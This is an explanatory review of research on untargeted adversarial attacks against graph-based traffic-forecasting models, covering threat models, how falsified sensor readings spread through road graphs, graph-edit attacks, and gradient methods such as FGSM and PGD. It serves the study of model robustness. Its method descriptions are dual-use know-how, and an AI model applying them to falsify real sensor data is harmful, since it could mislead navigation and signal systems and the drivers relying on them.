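# Untargeted adversarial attacks on traffic-flow prediction models and the congestion they could cause

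## How traffic forecasters work and what an untargeted attack changes

Traffic forecasting means predicting road conditions some minutes ahead, usually as a speed or vehicle count for each stretch of road. Navigation apps, ride-hailing services and traffic-signal operators use these predictions to choose routes, dispatch cars and manage queues. The leading forecasters in the research literature are neural networks that learn from past readings from road sensors and a graph of how those sensors relate to one another.

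Researchers found in 2013 that small, calculated changes to a deep neural network's input can cause large errors in its output. Around 2021, several groups began to test traffic forecasters for the same weakness. In an untargeted attack, the attacker falsifies some sensor readings to make the forecast wrong across the whole network, without singling out a particular road. This could produce false congestion, which appears in the forecast but not on the road. Drivers and signals might respond to it and create real queues elsewhere. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun warned in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that a hacker could cause severe congestion this way, and even a citywide breakdown. Their experiments measured forecasts rather than traffic, so the claim that an attack would cause real congestion needs separate evidence.

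### From sensor readings to a forecast

A forecast issued at 8 a.m. for the freeways of Los Angeles starts with data from loop detectors, coils of wire under the road that register passing vehicles. Navigation companies rely more on location data from drivers' phones. California's detector network produces a sample every 30 seconds. Yu, Yin and Zhu (2017), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks*, combined these samples into five-minute readings, 288 per sensor per day, and filled gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. They then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, a routine step that puts all inputs on a common scale.

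The forecaster receives the last twelve readings from every sensor, so for this forecast the hour from seven to eight. With 207 sensors that makes 2,484 numbers. Yu and colleagues predicted conditions 15, 30 and 45 minutes ahead; many later studies predict all twelve five-minute steps of the coming hour. In symbols,

$$\hat{Y} = f(X),$$

where $X$ is a table with one row per sensor and one column per past reading, $f$ is the trained forecaster, and $\hat{Y}$ is a table of predictions with one column per future step. Training consists of running $f$ on old data, comparing $\hat{Y}$ with the values $Y$ that the sensors later recorded, and adjusting the model's parameters to shrink the difference.

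The usual yardstick for that difference is the mean absolute error, or MAE. For $N$ sensors and $T$ future steps it is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\hat{Y}_{it}-Y_{it}\right|.$$

The vertical bars discard the sign of each error, so a forecast 10 mph too high and one 10 mph too low both add 10 to the sum, even though the direction of the error matters for congestion.

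### The road graph and graph convolution

Congestion on one road slows the roads that feed into it, so readings from neighbouring sensors help predict traffic at a given sensor. Researchers give the forecaster these relationships as a road graph, whose nodes are sensors or road segments and whose links join related nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ represents this graph as a table of numbers, where the entry $A_{ij}$ gives the strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$.

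In the simplest version the entry is 1 for connected roads and 0 otherwise. A common alternative lets the weight fall with distance:

$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

with the entry set to zero for pairs that lie too far apart. Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two sensors and $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight decays. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, measured that distance along the road. Two sensors on opposite carriageways of a freeway may stand a few metres apart and still record very different speeds, because a driver would need a long detour to get from one to the other. Their graph also has directions, since downstream traffic influences a sensor's future speed more than upstream traffic does.

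The layer that puts the graph to work is the graph convolution, which mixes each node's data with that of its neighbours. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, give the standard form:

$$H^{(l+1)} = g\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ is the table of numbers entering layer $l$, with one row per node, and $H^{(0)}$ is the input $X$. $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from each node to itself, rescaled so that nodes with many links don't dominate. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted mix of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Multiplying by $W^{(l)}$, whose entries the model learns in training, recombines the numbers within each row. The function $g$ then applies a nonlinear rule, such as turning negative values into zero.

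As a simplified example, suppose sensor B sits between sensors A and C, and the layer averages the three readings to compute B's new value. If all three report 60 mph, B's new value is 60. If an attacker makes C report 30, B's new value drops to 50, although B's own reading is accurate and the road there is clear. Later layers can amplify or dampen that change, depending on the learned weights.

### Models, datasets and deployed systems

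Three forecasters appear in most of the attack studies. STGCN, from Yu and colleagues, places a graph convolution between two filters that slide along the time axis. DCRNN, from Li and colleagues, treats traffic as spreading along the graph in both directions and builds this into a recurrent network, which reads the past step by step while carrying a memory forward. *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) introduced Graph WaveNet, which learns an extra adjacency matrix from the data so it can relate sensors that behave alike even if the supplied graph doesn't link them.

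The models also differ in how they produce the later steps of a forecast. Graph WaveNet outputs the whole hour at once. STGCN and DCRNN predict one step at a time and feed each prediction back in as if it were a reading, so an early error becomes part of the input for every later step.

The METR-LA dataset holds four months of speeds from 207 loop detectors on Los Angeles County highways, recorded in 2012. PEMS-BAY holds speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. PeMS-D4 holds traffic flow rather than speed, measured at 307 sensors in vehicles per five minutes.

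The table below shows forecasters' errors on the two speed datasets without an attack, as a baseline for judging attacks. The model figures come from Wu and colleagues. The last row, from Li and colleagues, shows a method that ignores live traffic and predicts from a weighted average of earlier periods.

| MAE in mph | METR-LA, 15 min | METR-LA, 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 15 min | PEMS-BAY, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
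| STGCN | 2.88 | 4.59 | 1.36 | 2.49 |
| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.60 | 1.38 | 2.07 |
| Graph WaveNet | 2.69 | 3.53 | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| Historical average | 4.16 | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2.88 |

The models do not beat the historical average by much, and STGCN does not beat it at all on METR-LA when forecasting one hour ahead. An attack that adds two or three mph to the average error can therefore leave users worse off than if they had relied on the historical average.

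Zhang (2026) points out in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* that deployed forecasters are proprietary, but two companies have published fairly detailed accounts. Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021) describe Google's model in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*. It works on chains of about 20 road segments, each 50 to 100 metres long. For every segment, it takes live speeds and travel times in seventeen two-minute windows, along with averages for the same time of day and day of the week over the past 17 weeks. It predicts the time needed to drive the chain, rather than speeds, for departures from now up to an hour ahead. DeepMind (2020), Google's partner in the work, explained that the model uses historical data because live data accurately describe current traffic but not the traffic a driver will meet 10, 20 or 50 minutes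 into a trip. Google said that its arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips and that graph neural networks had reduced the share of inaccurate ones.

Baidu Maps is closer to the academic pattern. *DuETA* (Huang, Huang et al., 2022) describes its deployed model, which also predicts travel times. The model divides the past hour into twelve five-minute slots and takes the median, highest, lowest and mean speed on each road link, along with the number of records behind them. Its graph connects each link to its direct neighbours and to the five links, two to five steps away, whose traffic has correlated most strongly with its own on past trips.

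Baidu's and Google's systems both combine data from neighbouring roads, so they could share the same basic weakness. But both also use inputs that an hour of falsified live readings would barely change. Baidu's uses road length and type, and Google's uses 17 weeks of averages. These inputs may make the forecasts more stable. The attack studies discussed here tested public research models, so their percentages are not estimates for a commercial service, particularly as both companies may have changed their systems since those accounts were published.

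### What the attacker changes

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the readings, a table of the same shape as $X$ with zeros in the row of every sensor left alone. Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, state the problem as a maximization, which in simplified notation reads

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(X+\delta),\,Y\big) \quad \text{with at most } \eta \text{ sensors falsified, none by more than } \varepsilon.$$

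$\mathcal{L}$ is the forecast error, such as the MAE, and the limits $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ make up the budget. The attacker leaves everything else unchanged, including the model and the adjacency matrix. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun argue that changing the graph would be unrealistic because it would mean rearranging the sensor network.

Researchers give the attacker a budget, which limits how many sensors can be changed and by how much, because an attacker free to rewrite every reading could obtain almost any forecast. The limit on the number of sensors represents the difficulty of reaching them, and the limit on size represents the risk of discovery. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun capped the change in kilometres per hour, at a level that ordinary traffic often reaches by itself. Zhu and colleagues capped it as a fraction of the true reading and weighted each sensor by its number of links,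 so that changing a well-connected sensor uses up more of the total. Zhang objects to size limits of this kind because they come from image research, where a change has to be too small for a person to see. Someone who controls a road sensor can report any value the hardware permits, and risks discovery when that value clashes with nearby sensors or with the previous few minutes of readings. The objection seems right as far as concealment goes, and it means that a small $\varepsilon$ in an experiment does not by itself make the attack realistic.

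A localized attack has the same form, but its score counts only the errors on a few chosen roads, such as a corridor whose predicted travel time the attacker wants to inflate. The word "targeted" causes some confusion here, because in image research it describes an attacker who picks the wrong answer in advance. The attacker chooses which roads to affect separately from which false forecast to produce, so an attack can be untargeted in the road sense and still aim at a specific false forecast.

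The attacks discussed here target a trained forecaster in use. Poisoning, by contrast, falsifies the data a model learns from, so the harm is already in its parameters when it goes into service. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun write of "poisoning" a sensor when they mean falsifying what it sends to a finished model, which is an attack in use. The distinction may be less clear in practice. Liu, Liu and Jiang note that companies usually keep updating their forecasters with fresh data, sometimes hourly. Readings falsified to mislead a current forecast could then end up in the data used for the next update.

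Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and the true future values $Y$ in the formula above. No one can have these values during a live attack, because at 11:30 no sensor has measured the traffic of 11:35. White-box experiments therefore use recorded data. They show roughly how much damage an attack could do and supply examples for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. A grey-box attacker has the model but must guess $Y$. Liu, Liu and Jiang use the forecaster's own prediction, with a little random variation added, as the guess, and treat the grey-box attack as the main practical case. A black-box attacker has neither the model nor $Y$, but can send inputs to the forecaster and observe its outputs, or train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and craft perturbations on it in the hope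 that they also work on the real one. Zhu and colleagues consider the black-box setting the natural assumption for traffic, since present and predicted conditions are public but the model is not.

Papers use these labels inconsistently. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun call their single-sensor attack white-box, but it is grey-box by the definitions just given because it needs no future values. Zhu and colleagues designed their diffusion attack to need only the forecaster's inputs and outputs, but Zhang's comparison of earlier work lists it as white-box.

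### Any error, the opposite state, or lower speed

Studies of untargeted attacks have at least three aims, and discussions of the results often fail to distinguish them. Suppose traffic is flowing at 60 mph on one road and has slowed to 15 mph in a jam on another.

An attacker who maximizes forecast error, as in the formula of Liu, Liu and Jiang, gains as much from a forecast of 75 mph as from one of 45 mph on the clear road, where the true speed is 60 mph. If the forecast is 10 mph too high on half the network and 10 mph too low on the other half, the MAE is 10 mph but the average predicted speed is correct. On a freely flowing freeway, the errors may lean somewhat towards low speeds, because the true speed is already near the top of its range and leaves more room for error below it than above. In a jam, there is more room above. The attacker's objective does not include congestion, so a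 rise in MAE is not evidence of it.

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun push each road's forecast towards the opposite of its current state. Their method gives each road a false goal, which is the highest speed in the dataset if the road's latest speed is below average and the lowest otherwise. The attacker then looks for the perturbation that brings the forecast closest to these goals. In the example, the clear road's forecast moves towards a standstill and the jammed road's towards free flow. They chose this approach because the attacker doesn't know the future speeds. An attacker could instead assume that the next speed will equal the latest one and push the forecast away from it, but this introduced an error of 3.3% on their California data. Guessing only whether a road will be fast or slow introduced an error of 0.56%, and perturbations based on that guess did more damage. At night, when most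 roads are clear, the attack would create false congestion over most of the network. In the rush hour, it would also hide real jams.

Zhu and colleagues tried to lower the predicted speed everywhere. Their general formula rewards any change in the forecast, but in the experiments they instead minimized the signed difference between the falsified forecast and the original one, to create what they call virtual congestion. Of the three aims, only this one consistently produces false congestion, though on a road that is already jammed it just exaggerates a real queue. Their main reported measure averages the absolute change at each node, so it shows how much the forecasts moved, but the direction has to be inferred from the objective.

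### Why speed and flow are not interchangeable

In the strict sense, traffic flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point in a given time, and it equals density (vehicles per mile of road) multiplied by speed. Li and colleagues use the term loosely for the general state of traffic, and the experiments in their paper predict speeds.

Because flow is density times speed, a nearly empty lane and a jammed one can have the same flow. A lane with 5 vehicles per mile moving at 65 mph carries 325 vehicles an hour, or about 27 in five minutes. So does a lane with 130 vehicles per mile moving at 2.5 mph. A forecast of 27 vehicles per five minutes fits both, but their speeds distinguish them.

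An attacker who pushes a flow forecast down may therefore make roads look quiet, and one who pushes it up may suggest heavy but moving traffic. How a user interprets the forecast depends on what other data they have, such as speed or how long vehicles sit over the detector. This ambiguity mostly matters for interpreting future work, because attack studies so far have concentrated on speed. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun; Liu, Liu and Jiang; and Zhu and colleagues all used speed data. Zhang's three datasets included flow data from PeMS-D4, where a localized attack on a five-sensor corridor raised DCRNN's error there from 6.2 to 152.7 vehicles per five minutes. The attack made the forecast useless, but the size of the error alone doesn't show whether the forecast indicated a jam.

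## How a false reading spreads through the road graph

One false reading can spread through graph convolution and spoil the forecast for roads whose own sensors are accurate. An attacker relies on this spread to degrade a whole network by falsifying a few sensors. Researchers have proved limits on how far the error can travel and how large it can grow.

### What averaging does to an error

In a hypothetical example, a long line of sensors runs along a freeway, each linked to the sensors just before and after it. In every layer, the forecaster replaces each sensor's value with the plain average of that value and its two neighbours' values. One sensor reports speeds 15 km/h too low, and all the others are accurate. The table shows the resulting error in km/h at the falsified sensor and at sensors further away in either direction.

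| | Falsified sensor | 1 link away | 2 links away | 3 links away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After two layers | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| After three layers | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

In the first layer, the falsified sensor and its two neighbours each take in a third of the error, which makes their values 5 km/h too low. In the second layer, the falsified sensor averages these three values and stays 5 km/h too low. Each neighbour averages two of them with one correct value and ends up 3.3 km/h too low. A sensor two links away averages one of them with two correct values and ends up 1.7 km/h too low.

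Each layer spreads the error one link further, but the total doesn't grow. Counting both directions, each row of the table adds up to 15 km/h. On a line of 200 sensors, that is an average change of 0.075 km/h per sensor, however many layers the model has. Extra links wouldn't help the attacker either. If every sensor had 14 neighbours instead of two, the first layer would spread the error over 15 sensors, changing each by 1 km/h. A single bad sensor would therefore have almost no effect on a forecaster that only averaged.

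### How far the error can travel

Zhu and colleagues proved the general form of the pattern in the table: in a model with $L$ graph layers, a false reading can affect only the forecasts of nodes within $L$ links. Their proof compares two runs of the same forecaster, one on the true readings and one on the falsified ones, and follows the difference between them through the layers. Each layer multiplies the difference by the rescaled adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ and by the learned weights. The nonlinear rule they assume, which turns negative values into zero, cannot enlarge it. After $L$ layers, the squared change $\phi_i$ in the forecast for node $i$ satisfies

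$$\phi_i \;\le\; M\,w^{L}\,\Big\|\big(\hat{A}^{L}\big)_{i}\,|\delta|\Big\|^2,$$

where $|\delta|$ holds the sizes of the attacker's changes, $w$ limits the size of the learned weights, and $M$ is a constant that depends on the model's final step. The subscript $i$ picks out one row of $\hat{A}^L$, the adjacency matrix multiplied by itself until it appears $L$ times.

The entry of $\hat{A}^L$ for two nodes is zero unless a path of at most $L$ links joins them. If node $h$ is more than $L$ links from node $i$, its readings do not enter the formula for node $i$, so no falsification at $h$, however large, can change the forecast at $i$. According to Zhu and colleagues, most graph-based traffic forecasters have three graph layers or fewer.

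They also falsified a single node's readings in three forecasters and measured the effect at increasing distances. The attack mainly affected that node and those one or two links away, and the effect faded beyond that. They concluded that an attacker targeting the whole network has to spread the falsified sensors across it. Both the proof and the experiment used simpler settings than many forecasters do. The proof covers a model that runs once and moves data between sensors only through its graph layers, and the forecasters in the experiment predicted just one five-minute step.

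### How large the error can grow

The limit proved by Liu, Liu and Jiang concerns the total change in the forecast. In the notation used for the attacker's budget, with $\eta$ sensors falsified by at most $\varepsilon$ each, it reads

$$\big\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\big\|^2 \;\le\; (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta.$$

The left side is the sum of the squared changes over all sensors. $C$ is the network's maximum degree, the number of neighbours of its best-connected node. $\lambda$ is a limit on the size of the learned weights in any layer, and $\beta$ is a limit on how steeply the nonlinear rule can respond to its input.

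The proof again works layer by layer. A node takes in changes from at most $C$ neighbours, and its own change reaches at most $C$ others, so the sum of squared changes can grow by a factor of $C^2$ in each layer. The weights and the nonlinear rule contribute further factors of $\lambda^2$ and $\beta^2$. These factors compound over $L$ layers, which gives the exponent $2L$. The initial squared change is at most $\varepsilon^2$ at each of $\eta$ sensors. Taking square roots gives a limit that doubles when the attacker doubles the size of the falsification and rises by 41% when the attacker doubles the number of falsified sensors. In a two-layer model, doubling the maximum degree quadruples the limit.

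An upper bound may be much larger than the change a real attack causes. In the line of sensors, each node has three neighbours, counting itself. With two layers and with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, the formula gives a bound of 9 × 15 = 135 km/h, measured as the square root of the summed squares. The actual change by the same measure is 7.3 km/h. The bound is so much larger because the proof replaces the averaging weights of one third with 1, which removes the dilution. The proof also assumes that every node has the maximum number of neighbours and that all the errors reinforce one another.

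On real networks the gap can be very large. In the data of Zhu and colleagues, the 207 Los Angeles detectors have 14 links each on average. Even with this average in place of the maximum, the formula allows a 15 km/h error at one sensor to change the forecast by 2,940 km/h. By the same measure, shifting the forecast for all 207 detectors by 100 km/h would be a change of only about 1,440 km/h.

As Liu, Liu and Jiang allowed larger changes to the Bay Area data, the forecast error first rose and then fell slightly, whereas the bound keeps rising. They suspected that the step that keeps each change within the budget had made the perturbations less varied. The bound also limits how much the forecast changes, not how much worse it becomes, and some changes improve a poor forecast by moving it closer to the true speed.

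The effect of degree is particularly uncertain. More links let an error reach more roads, but they also dilute the error at each road by adding accurate readings from other neighbours. Zhang found that attacks did more damage where a road had fewer redundant neighbours, which fits the dilution in the averaging example better than it fits the bound. Zhu and colleagues shifted forecasts more in Hong Kong, where roads have two links on average, than in Los Angeles. That comparison is inconclusive because each sensor counted against the attacker's budget according to its number of links. A budget of 50 would cover 25 average roads in Hong Kong but only three average detectors in Los Angeles.

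### How learned weights amplify an error

Averaging alone dilutes an error, so a few sensors can have a large effect only if the learned weights amplify the error. If each of the two layers in the example doubled its result after averaging, the errors of 5, 3.3 and 1.7 km/h would become 20, 13.3 and 6.7 km/h. The total over the line would be 60 km/h, four times the original error.

Training may not remove weights that amplify a false reading if they work well on normal data. Suppose a forecaster predicts the speed on a road as three times the reading from the next sensor downstream minus twice the road's own reading. When both sensors report 100 km/h, the forecast is correct at 300 − 200 = 100. If the downstream speed really falls to 90 while the road's own reading stays at 100, the forecast drops to 70. This may be sensible, because jams grow backwards from the point where traffic slows,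 and a first drop in speed is often followed by a larger one. But a falsified reading of 90 has the same effect, so an error of 10 km/h at one sensor lowers the forecast for the road behind it by 30 km/h. The numbers are invented, but DCRNN and Graph WaveNet do learn separate weights for a sensor's own data and its neighbours' data, which lets them respond to differences in this way.

Neighbouring sensors usually give similar readings, so a forecasting model's training data contains few examples of one sensor's readings conflicting with those of all its neighbours. An attacker can search for the conflicting readings that change the model's forecast most.

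An experiment by Liu, Liu and Jiang suggests that amplification matters in practice. They chose 10% of the Bay Area sensors at random and changed their speed readings by less than 50%. They reported that accuracy in the morning peak dropped by 60.4% at the falsified sensors and by up to 47% at neighbouring ones. With plain averaging, the accurate readings around a neighbouring sensor would usually have diluted the error much more.

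### One falsified sensor among 200

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun falsified the readings of only one sensor. The attacker doesn't know the future speeds, so they push every road's forecast towards the "opposite state", which is fast for a slow road and slow for a fast one. The forecast doesn't have to reach that state, because the attacker only uses it to tell whether raising or lowering the forecast will make the error larger.

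The damage depends heavily on which sensor is attacked. Working out a new perturbation for every sensor at every moment would take a lot of computing, so Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun scored each candidate sensor by the damage from one fixed perturbation applied at many different times. They narrowed the search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them to produce new ones. Testing every sensor in turn identified the same one. Attacking the sensor with the most links did far less damage. This is further evidence against using the number of links to judge vulnerability, and it suggests that the learned weights matter more.

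The attack raised three forecasters' average error across the sensors by 15.2%, 16.7% and 15.5% in a test on 200 sensors from PeMS, California's detector network. The error rose by more than 30% at 17, 22 and 21 sensors respectively, or about one in ten.

The study calls these figures an accuracy drop. A 15% drop means that the error is 15% larger than it was without the attack, not that accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. If the forecaster is normally wrong by 3 km/h, about Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY one hour ahead, a 15% drop leaves it wrong by 3.45 km/h. Few drivers would notice this on an average road, although the change is larger at the worst-affected sensors.

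The percentages also aren't directly comparable with those of Liu, Liu and Jiang, who divide the increase in error by the error under attack instead of the normal error. Their headline degradation of 67.8% means that the average error more than tripled, from 1.98 to 6.13. If they calculated the 47% drop at neighbouring sensors the same way, the error there nearly doubled.

The single-sensor attack adds little error in absolute terms, but far more than averaging could produce. With a normal error of 3 km/h, a 15% increase adds 0.45 km/h at each of 200 sensors, or 90 km/h in total. If the forecaster only averaged the false readings into its predictions, a sensor that was wrong by 15 km/h throughout the hour would add just a sixth of that. However, the attacker needs the model and has to search it for the sensor and pattern of readings that cause the most error. An ordinary sensor fault would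 rarely hit both.

### Why one sensor can affect distant roads

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun concluded that a perturbation at one sensor can spread through a large part of the graph. This is compatible with the finding that errors stay within $L$ links and fade after one or two, because a link in the graph may span a long stretch of road, and many forecasting models pass data through the graph more times than their number of layers suggests.

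A false reading can spread widely partly because some road graphs are dense. With 14 links per sensor, as in Los Angeles, two steps could reach up to 14 + 14 × 13 = 196 other sensors, nearly the whole network of 207. The true number is smaller because sensors that share a neighbour are often neighbours themselves. But the graph links sensors by their distance along the road, so one link can skip several sensors. On a line where each road has only two links, two steps reach four other roads.

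Learned links can remove the distance limit altogether. For Graph WaveNet's learned adjacency matrix, Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *ADVERSPARSE* (2022), give the formula

$$\tilde{A} = \text{SoftMax}\big(\text{ReLU}(E_1E_2^{\top})\big).$$

$E_1$ and $E_2$ each hold a short list of learned numbers for every sensor, and multiplying them gives a score for every pair of sensors. ReLU turns negative scores into zero. SoftMax raises $e$ to the power of each score and rescales every row to add up to 1. Since $e^0$ is 1, even a pair with a score of zero gets a small positive weight, so the learned matrix links every sensor directly to every other one. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues still holds on this graph, but a false reading can reach the entire network in a single layer. Most of these links may be too weak to matter, but the strong ones can join sensors far apart on the road.

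A false reading also spreads further when a model feeds its predictions back in as inputs, as STGCN and DCRNN do. On a line of sensors, with two graph layers that each span one link, a false reading distorts the first prediction up to two links away. The error can reach four links away in the second prediction and 24 in the twelfth. DCRNN also mixes its memory of past readings across the graph at every step, so an old false reading has been through many rounds of mixing before the forecast begins. Zhang found DCRNN the most vulnerable of five forecasters, although in attacks on a few chosen roads rather than the whole network. The single-node test by Zhu and colleagues did not feed predictions back in, which helps explain why the effect stayed so close to the falsified node.

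Showing how much each of these mechanisms contributes would require experiments that switch them off one at a time. Zhu and colleagues found that A3T-GCN was generally the easiest of their three forecasters to disrupt. Their only explanation involving such a mechanism, a suggestion that the model's attention layers had strengthened the connections between nodes, is doubtful because those layers decide how much weight to give different moments in time rather than different links between roads.

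The extent of the spread in the single-sensor experiment also depends on the threshold. Error rose by less than 30% at about nine in ten sensors, and the attack barely affected one of the sensors whose forecasts Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun plotted. The experiment shows that attacking a single sensor can measurably increase forecast error well beyond its own road, but not that it can create false congestion across a city, particularly since the attack also hides real jams.

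### Attacks on the graph itself

An attacker might try to change the road graph instead of the readings. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Graph WaveNet by deleting links from the graph supplied to the trained model while leaving every reading accurate. They looked for the set of deletions that increases the forecast error most. This set is hard to find by small adjustments because a link is either present or absent, so their method lets each deletion take a value between 0 and 1, adjusts these values to increase the error, and rounds them to a permitted set of deletions. It repeats these steps until the adjusted and rounded versions agree.

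The table gives the average error for forecasts 30 minutes ahead with 10% of the links removed (about 150 of the 1,515 links in the METR-LA graph).

| MAE in mph, 30 min ahead | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|
| No links removed | 2.682 | 1.310 |
| 10% removed at random | 2.715 | 1.324 |
| 10% removed between well-connected sensors | 2.739 | 1.348 |
| 10% chosen by *ADVERSPARSE* | 2.794 | 1.369 |

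The chosen deletions did more harm than the alternatives at every level the researchers tried, up to 90% of all links. At 10%, though, the chosen deletions raised the error by only 4.2% on METR-LA and 4.5% on PEMS-BAY. Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that Graph WaveNet's learned links cannot make up for the missing ones. The figures support only the weaker claim that the learned links don't make up for all of the loss. The comparison did not include a version of the model without learned links, so it cannot show how much those links helped.

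A later attack did far more damage than *ADVERSPARSE*. *Ants* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) allowed the attacker to add false links as well as delete real ones, and to use a different graph for each moment in the input. The method concentrates its changes at the moments when they would harm the forecast most. On flow data from California, three forecasting models had average errors of 17 to 24 vehicles per five minutes before the attack, which added another 18 to 23. Adding links may explain much of the difference between the two attacks, because a false link can mix the traffic of a busy freeway into the forecast for a quiet road, whereas deleting a link withholds useful data.

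The attack changed at most 1% of links at any one moment, but Ran and colleagues calculated that 1% from all possible pairs of sensors rather than from the links that exist. On a network the size of METR-LA, this would allow 214 changes, equal to 14% of its real links.

The more serious objection is that an attacker could rarely change the graph at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues compare their deletions to a jam caused by blocking a few important roads. Blocking a road changes the speeds that sensors record, but the adjacency matrix is stored with the model and changes only when the operator edits it. Zhu and colleagues treat the graph as fixed for this reason. Because some forecasters learn the graph in training, Liu, Liu and Jiang regard it as part of the model, which their attacker can't alter.

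Ran and colleagues argue that an attacker could intercept the graph data on its way from roadside sensors to the server that runs the forecaster. This assumes that the sensors send the graph along with their readings, but the standard research forecasters don't work that way. Even where sensors do send the graph, an attacker who controlled that connection could falsify the readings directly. Graph attacks are therefore more useful for testing how much a forecaster relies on its links than for modeling a likely threat.

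In some models, false readings can also change the graph indirectly. ASTGCN, one of the forecasters that Ran and colleagues attacked, uses attention to adjust the strength of its links based on current readings. Someone who falsifies a sensor's readings may therefore influence how strongly the model links different roads, without altering the stored graph.

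## Attacks that use the forecaster's gradients

An attacker exploits a forecaster's learned weights by finding the false readings that those weights amplify most. A single forecast for 325 Bay Area sensors uses twelve readings from each, or 3,900 numbers in total, and random changes to them would mostly cancel out. An attacker with a copy of the model can use its gradients to calculate much more damaging changes.

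### What the gradient measures

The gradient of the forecast error is a table of the same shape as the readings $X$. Each entry gives the rate at which the error would grow if the corresponding reading rose slightly. If the entry is positive, raising the reading increases the error. If it is negative, lowering the reading does, and if it is near zero, the reading hardly matters. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's weights and reduce the error, while an attacker adjusts the readings instead to increase it. A computer gets all 3,900 entries by working backwards through the model once, without testing each reading separately.

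The invented forecaster triples the downstream reading and subtracts twice the road's own reading, so when both sensors report 100 km/h, it predicts 100 km/h. If the true speed turns out to be 105 km/h, the forecast is 5 km/h too low, and lowering it further adds to the error. Lowering the downstream reading by 1 km/h adds 3 km/h to the error, and raising the road's own reading by 1 km/h adds 2 km/h. The gradient of the error is therefore −3 for the downstream reading and 2 for the road's own reading.

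If the true speed were 95, the signs would reverse and the attacker would push the forecast up. So a small error in the original forecast can determine whether the attack makes the model predict a slowdown or an impossibly high speed.

### One step or many

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for image recognition. It changes every reading by the full limit $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error:

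$$\delta = \varepsilon\;\text{sign}\big(\nabla_X\,\mathcal{L}(f(X),Y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_X\,\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, and the sign function turns each entry into 1, −1 or 0. In the example, if the attacker can change each reading by at most 10 km/h, they report 90 downstream and 110 on the road itself. The forecast becomes 270 − 220 = 50, and the error grows from 5 to 55 km/h.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when it changes the category the model predicts, but a traffic forecast has no categories. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) explains that early attacks on forecasters kept the image methods but replaced the classification error with the average squared or absolute error. The success of these attacks is a matter of degree, so the way researchers calculate a percentage can greatly affect how serious an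 attack looks.

FGSM uses only the gradient at the true readings. In the invented forecaster, the gradient stays the same until the forecast crosses the true speed, so one step increases the error as much as possible in that direction. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the readings, and a step that increases the error at first may stop doing so long before it reaches the limit. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, saw signs of this in models that predict how many people enter and leave each square kilometre of a city. Against one of their three models, FGSM became slightly less effective when they allowed larger changes.

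Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids much of this problem by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(X^{(k)} + \alpha\;\text{sign}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(f(X^{(k)}),Y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript counts the steps and $\alpha$ is their size. The clip function keeps every reading within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. PGD usually starts from a random point within this limit, which makes it less likely to get stuck where no small step helps. Another version adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients that keeps one unhelpful gradient from changing the direction of the search. In the first tests by Ali and colleagues, PGD was generally the strongest attack. Zhang found that the damage to traffic forecasts grew with the number of steps and then levelled off.

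### Attacking without knowing the future

Both formulas contain $Y$, the true future traffic, which no one can know during a live attack. Liu, Liu and Jiang therefore use stand-in labels, the forecaster's own prediction plus a little random noise:

$$\tilde{Y} = f(X) + \text{noise}.$$

The attack then pushes the forecast away from its original value rather than from the true value. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) similarly defines an untargeted attack as one that maximizes the error relative to the model's raw output. Liu, Liu and Jiang add the noise to vary the direction of the attack, but it also gives the attacker a gradient to follow. Without it, the stand-in label would equal the forecast, and the squared error and its gradient would both be zero.

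They also assume that the newest readings may not be available in time. In that case, the attacker uses the forecaster again to predict them from earlier readings.

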